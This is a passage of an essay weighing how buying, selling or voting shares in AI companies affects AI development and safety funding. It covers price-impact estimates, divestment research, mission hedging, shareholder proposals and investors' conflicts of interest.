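### Estimates of larger effects

Models like this one assume that investors readily swap one company's shares for another's. Some imply that a 1% change in the number of shares on offer moves the price by only 0.02 basis points, but measured effects are closer to half a percent. If selling $1 of shares lowers a company's market value by $1, as Bouchaud's review suggests, the $6 billion sale would lower the combined $18 trillion value of AI companies by 0.03%. If their cost of capital is 8%, this would raise it by about 0.27 basis points, which is more than twenty times the formula's answer but still very small.

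The measurements are also disputed. Van Binsbergen, David and Opp argue that the usual methods for estimating how investors respond to prices are off by orders of magnitude and sometimes get the direction wrong. If they are right, the true figure could be much closer to what the formula gives.

In *Pricing Investor Impact* (2023), Jonathan Harris estimates the effect on companies' funding more directly. He calculates how much of a change in investors' demand for a company's shares is met by a change in the company's supply, with other investors absorbing the rest. For the average large or medium-sized US company, he estimates 3%, so buying $100 of shares provides about $3 of extra capital. If the company spends a tenth of that on AI, the purchase adds 30 cents to AI spending, about twice the 2023 estimate for Microsoft. If it spends half, the purchase adds $1.50.

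Harris considers 3% enough for investors to have a significant impact even through heavily traded shares. The figure is an average from a calibrated model. It should be higher for companies that issue more shares when the price rises, as small data-center firms may, and for those whose existing investors are reluctant to trade. Three percent of the $6 billion sale is $180 million, less than a thousandth of what Amazon alone plans to spend on capital projects in 2026.

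Other evidence of larger effects comes from fossil fuels. Becht (2025), in *Shareholders and Divestment Decisions*, argues that divestment can have an outsized effect on share prices. A sale can only do this by itself if it is large and few investors are willing to buy at a slightly lower price. A few worried people selling Alphabet shares meet neither condition. Becht also sees divestment as a way to pressure companies, but someone who quietly declines to buy Nvidia shares doesn't pressure Nvidia.

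*Equity portfolio divestment leads to lower CO2 emissions* (Klein, Rohleder and colleagues, 2021) links share sales by European and US funds to lower emissions at the companies whose shares were sold. It is hard to know how much of the drop the sales caused, since funds may also sell shares in companies that are already shrinking. Fossil fuel divestment also involves far more money than anyone has withdrawn from AI companies over safety concerns.

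### Whether dearer capital makes companies behave better

If divestment did raise a company's cost of capital, the company might respond by behaving worse. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue studied more than 3,000 large companies between 2002 and 2020, dividing them into five groups by greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2023), they found that the most polluting companies emitted more per dollar when their cost of capital rose, while the least polluting barely changed. After a bad year for the industry, emissions per dollar rose most at polluting companies with a lot of debt.

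Their explanation is that old, dirty equipment brings in cash now, while cleaner equipment costs money up front and pays off later. A company that fears bankruptcy or faces expensive financing puts more weight on the immediate cash. Davies and Van Wesep reach a similar conclusion for a different reason in *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment*. They argue that the usual ways of paying executives reward them for doing more harm when investors divest.

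An AI company short of money might likewise cut safety testing, or release a model early to bring in revenue. But the pollution result may not apply directly to AI. Hartzmark and Shue measure emissions per dollar of revenue, and they say that raising the cost of capital is not counterproductive for investors who want an industry to shrink. People who want AI development to slow down are closer to those investors than to investors who want cleaner production at the same scale.

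The timing of the costs also differs. The harmful option in heavy industry is to keep running what already exists, whereas the AI spending that worries people most is on new data centers and more capable models, which cost a great deal now and may take years to pay off. Expensive capital discourages that kind of spending most. A struggling developer could therefore build less, but it could also take less care with what it has already built, and we can't tell from the pollution data which effect would matter more.

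## Holding AI shares to fund safety work or influence the company

Some people who worry about AI buy the shares even though they accept that doing so may slightly speed up AI development. They expect the profits, or the votes that come with the shares, to do more good than the purchase does harm.

### Donating the profits

ashl argued that share purchases add to AI spending. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, replied that an investor could easily offset the harm by donating.

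The employee first estimated how much AI spending a donation to METR could prevent. They assumed Nvidia might put $2 trillion into the AI buildout over a couple of years, or $1 trillion if AI development paused. They gave METR at least a 2.5% chance of contributing substantially to a pause if AI came to look unacceptably dangerous, and credited it with a tenth of the resulting $1 trillion reduction. This gives an expected reduction of $2.5 billion (2.5% × 10% × $1 trillion). If another $50 million doubled METR's effect, each donated dollar would prevent $50 of AI spending.

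Suppose someone buys $5 billion of Nvidia shares and half the money goes directly into data centers. A $50 million donation would offset that $2.5 billion, and the investor could cover the donation if Nvidia returned 1% more than the alternative investment. Nvidia had beaten the S&P 500 by about 500% over the previous five years.

ashl replied that the guesses about METR carry the argument. Companies can multiply their money too, since a dollar of lobbying against a pause might add $20 of AI spending. The lobbying changes the result less than one might expect, because companies spend most of their money on other things. If Nvidia put 1% of the extra $2.5 billion into lobbying at that rate, the investor would need an extra return of about 1.2% instead of 1%.

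ashl is right about the 50-to-1 figure, which can't hold for large sums. An extra 500% on $5 billion is $25 billion, and at 50 to 1 that would prevent $1.25 trillion of spending, more than the whole effect of a pause. But the employee was also far too pessimistic about the purchase. On Harris's average of 3%, buying $5 billion of shares provides $150 million of capital. Even if Nvidia spent all of it on AI, and each donated dollar prevented only one dollar of AI spending, a single extra return of 3% would cover the harm.

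It is harder to say whether to expect any extra return from AI shares. Someone who thinks they are fairly priced could fund the same donations from a diversified portfolio. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thinks the market underprices AI and keeps about half of his share investments in AI companies. He calculated that if AI companies grew from 5% of a stock index to 50%, they would beat the index tenfold, and an investor who owned none would miss about 95% of the possible gains. If AI companies already make up 30% of the market, they could beat the index at most about 3.3-fold, even if they came to make up all of it.

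The profits may also arrive too late. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence*, a response to the philosopher William MacAskill, includes the view that investing in AI to give more later is "a really bad bet." By the time the profits arrive, an AI disaster may already have happened, or safety work may have more money than it can use.

### Mission hedging

Mission hedging means holding assets that gain value when a donor's cause most needs money. If AI advances quickly, safety work becomes more urgent and AI shares probably do well, so a donor who owns them can give more to that work.

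The numbers in the example below come from Hillebrandt's *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, which uses them for climate change and oil shares. In this example, a donor invests $1 million and gives away the earnings. Fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and the units of good are arbitrary.

| | Slow AI progress | Fast AI progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done per $1,000 | 10 | 100 | 55 |
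| Earnings, diversified fund | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Earnings, AI shares | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| Good done, diversified fund | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |
| Good done, AI shares | 100 | 6,000 | 3,050 |

The AI shares earn less on average but do about 11% more good. With these returns, they do more good only if a dollar does more than four times as much good when progress is fast as when it is slow. With Hillebrandt's numbers, it does ten times as much.

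The economist Brigitte Roth Tran introduced the strategy. As Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, shows, moving a dollar from asset k to asset j changes the expected good by

Cov(U, rⱼ − rₖ) + E[U] × E[rⱼ − rₖ]

Here U is the good that one more dollar does, and r is an asset's return. The covariance is positive when asset j does best in the worlds where money is most useful. For the $1 million in the table, the covariance adds 1,125 units and the lower average return subtracts 825, for a net gain of 300. Most investors diversify to remove idiosyncratic risk, but a mission hedger wants that risk if it rises and falls with the problem.

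Roth Tran gives the example of a foundation that fights lung cancer and buys tobacco shares. An advertising campaign that persuades a given fraction of smokers to quit helps more people when more people smoke. It isn't clear that AI safety works the same way. Fast progress makes safety research more urgent but leaves less time to do it, and it may bring in other donors. Hillebrandt accepted that, past some point, money might no longer help. In *Mission insurance* (American Economic Association, 2019), Roth Tran called mission hedging "a specific strategy for specific foundations."

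Hillebrandt nevertheless considered AI one of the best uses for this strategy, especially if AI advances gradually enough for donors to sell their shares and spend the money. He also required that the purchase itself not enable the harm, as seed money for a harmful startup could.

### Dickens's case against hedging AI progress

Michael Dickens's *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (2022) considers a donor who is gradually selling an old holding and can put the money into either AI shares or a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. Buying AI shares as a hedge is more useful if the pace of AI progress varies a lot and AI share prices follow it closely.

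Dickens estimated the variation from the revenue of US industries, results on machine learning benchmarks, and forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Estimates of its yearly standard deviation ranged from about 4% to 20%. The link with share prices was weak. Across US industries, the correlation between revenue growth and share returns was 0.21. Chip shares had a correlation of 0.17 with benchmark progress, barely above the S&P 500's 0.15.

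In the comparison with a global portfolio of shares and bonds, hedging needed the following correlations to win:

| Yearly variation in AI progress | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Less than 10% | Higher than is plausible |

Dickens thought a simple hedge, such as a chip fund, would reach about 0.2, and a carefully built one at most 0.5. Even on optimistic assumptions, hedging did worse than a more ambitious portfolio that he expected to return 9% a year.

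The main reason not to hold AI shares is that a donor could borrow to buy more of the global portfolio instead. Dickens expected AI shares to return 7% a year with a volatility of 25%, and the global portfolio to return 5% with a volatility of 9%. At his borrowing cost of 2%, a donor could hold about 2.8 times as much of the global portfolio and expect about 10% a year for the same risk as AI shares. In a world of fast AI progress, AI shares would have to return three percentage points a year above their expected 7% to match that.

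Dickens was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not move further into mission hedging, and 60% confident that they should not hold extra AI shares for any reason. He thought donors should probably hedge if they can't borrow, or if their hedge has a much higher correlation than he expected. Someone who expects AI shares to beat the stock market by one percentage point a year might also prefer them to the global portfolio, but he counted that as ordinary profit-seeking.

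Some of these inputs are out of date. In 2022 AI was a small part of Google's business and hardly affected its share price, whereas a donor can now buy Anthropic shares, so a correlation above 0.2 seems likely. Borrowing also costs more. Even Microsoft now pays roughly 6%, and at that rate borrowing to hold a portfolio that returns 5% loses money. Expected returns have probably risen too, so working out which strategy is now best would require redoing the whole calculation.

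AI shares can also fall when AI progress hasn't slowed. Chip and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion of market value in July 2026, according to *Most donors get risk wrong*, and Situational Awareness's forced sales added to the fall. A donor who had to sell shares that month to pay for grants would have had less to give, even though safety work needed just as much money.

### Voting instead of selling

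Shareholders can sell their shares, which economists call "exit," or press the company through votes or talks with its managers, which they call "voice." *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two in a model where a company can pay to stop doing harm.

Suppose slowing down would cost an AI company $1 billion and prevent $2 billion of harm. Someone who owns a millionth of the company would lose $1,000. If they give other people's welfare even a hundred-thousandth of the weight they give their own, they value the $1 billion net benefit at $10,000, so they vote to slow down. If most shareholders care even slightly about others, a binding vote therefore gives the best outcome for society. Selling shares in protest usually does worse, because indifferent investors buy most of the shares sold and only people who care a great deal find it worth selling. But if most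 shareholders care only about money, they win every vote, and selling works better.

The model assumes that everyone knows how large the harm is, but AI companies' shareholders disagree about whether there is any. It also assumes a binding vote on whether the company does harm. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2023) points out that no such vote currently exists.

One proposal is to use share purchases as a reward. An investor who "tilts" avoids most of a harmful industry but owns the companies that have reduced their harm. This gives companies a reason to improve, which owning none of them would not, but it also helps the improved companies grow. Tilting works best when a cheap change prevents much of the harm and managers care about the share price. When companies can do little about the harm, as with some weapons, the investor should own none of them.

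Tilting could reward an AI company for better security or more careful testing. It makes less sense for someone who thinks the danger comes from building more capable AI at all, because the careful company would build it too. Outsiders also struggle to tell which companies are careful, and in the model, tilting is less attractive when investors have poor information. The investor in the model is also large enough to move the share price, but few donors are.

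### Shareholder votes at AI companies

The activist fund Engine No. 1 owned only $40 million of Exxon stock when it spent $30 million on a campaign that put three climate-friendly directors on the company's board. At several AI companies, the founders have enough votes to defeat such a campaign.

Alphabet's shareholders voted on ten shareholder proposals in June 2026, and all ten failed. One, which would have given every share a single vote, won 31%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that it would have won 96% without the ten-vote shares, most of which belong to the company's founders. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, a similar proposal won 26.5%, according to *Meta AGM Results*. A request for a report on how Meta oversees the use of data in AI won 10.2%.

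Founders' votes don't fully explain the weak support for AI proposals. PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* lists 12.37% support for a similar request at Alphabet. A little under 40% of the other votes were in favor if the ten-vote shares all opposed the request and had about the same weight as in June 2026.

Microsoft has no controlling founder. In 2025, a proposal for a report on whether customers, such as armies, misuse its AI and cloud services won more than 26% of the vote. Shareholders will vote on it again on December 8, 2026, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The proposal's backers now own more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million a year earlier. Even if the proposal passes, the report won't directly affect how fast Microsoft builds AI.

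Getting a proposal onto the ballot is becoming harder. Amazon tried to exclude seven in 2026, and none reached a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*. The US markets regulator is moving to end federal oversight of these votes, though Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027 (Holloway 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). Support has also fallen. When Broccardo and colleagues wrote, social and environmental proposals were doing well, and 20% won a majority in 2021. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have since reduced their support, according to Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026).

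Public shareholders have almost no control over Anthropic, so someone who buys shares to influence its decisions can do little more than voice objections. Fortune reported in October 2026 that, under the company's filing to go public, a trust elects most of the board. The trustees cannot hold Anthropic shares directly. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

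Wanting to influence the company is a poor reason to buy many shares. When Roth Tran wrote, an investor who had held $2,000 of shares for a year could submit a shareholder proposal.

### Conflicts of interest

A pause in AI development would probably cost AI shareholders a lot of money, so owning the shares may make people less willing to support one. A commenter on Todd's post about a possible crash in AI stocks compared safety donors who own AI shares to climate donors who own oil companies. The commenter imagined a donor who says they would favor a pause if it were possible, but hopes their Anthropic shares will rise another tenfold first.

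Someone suggested holding the shares in a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go only to charity. The critic replied that people also like the idea of giving away a billion dollars, which could bias them just as much. Todd shared the worries about bias and about safety advocates losing credibility. He felt uneasy, but didn't think the damage would outweigh a tenfold gain. That argument is weaker now because the possible gains are smaller.

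Most people would probably mind losing savings to a pause, even though in principle a mission hedger shouldn't, since the money would be less needed. For someone who advises governments on AI, even a slight bias from owning shares could easily do more harm than the purchase. On Harris's average, buying $100,000 of shares provides only about $3,000 of capital, while bad advice on a single law could affect billions of dollars of spending. The bias matters much less for someone with no influence on AI policy.

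Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in Anthropic's first funding round, while the computer scientist Wei Dai chose not to. This was a primary investment in a private company. Tallinn describes his policy as roughly to "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety." He argues that well-known founders can raise money without him, and that his donations grow with his wealth and are more needed if AI advances quickly. But he accepts that it is fair to criticize someone who worries about AI for investing in it. He also says the policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives soon, because he can't easily sell shares in startups.

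Wei Dai turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. He didn't want to suggest that starting another AI company was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders would be careful enough. He also didn't want to become biased in Anthropic's favor. He recalls that the investment would have given him no say in the company, because the manager of the pooled investment vehicle held the votes. Anthropic's valuation has since risen about 1,500-fold, though early investors gained less because the company kept issuing new shares.

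One commenter told Wei Dai that he could have invested and said publicly that he didn't endorse the company. Another disagreed, arguing that early money matters more, that safety-minded investors helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, and that companies tend to shut critics out of later funding rounds. These are good reasons to be wary of backing a new AI company, but they hardly apply to buying Alphabet shares through a broker, which nobody else needs to know about. Either investment could bias the investor's judgment.

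### The view that profiting is wrong in itself

Some people think it is wrong to profit from a dangerous activity, whatever effect the investment has. Broccardo and colleagues give the example of the Philadelphia Quakers, who in 1758 required their members to stop holding slaves. The Quakers thought slavery was wrong and did not weigh the economic consequences. On this view, profiting from AI shares is wrong even if the purchase doesn't move the price and the investor donates the profits. The METR employee made an exception for this view, but otherwise thought that avoiding technology shares did much more harm than good.

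It is hard to say how far such a rule should reach. The critic who commented on Todd's post accepted funds that track the whole market, saying that nobody can withdraw from society completely. Another commenter replied that an S&P 500 fund is far from neutral on AI and that investors have alternatives. Many people who worry about AI don't think developing it is wrong in itself, but want companies to go more slowly or take more care, much as most investors who worry about climate change want companies to emit less. Someone who thinks developing AI is wrong has a reason to avoid the shares even if selling them would not slow AI.
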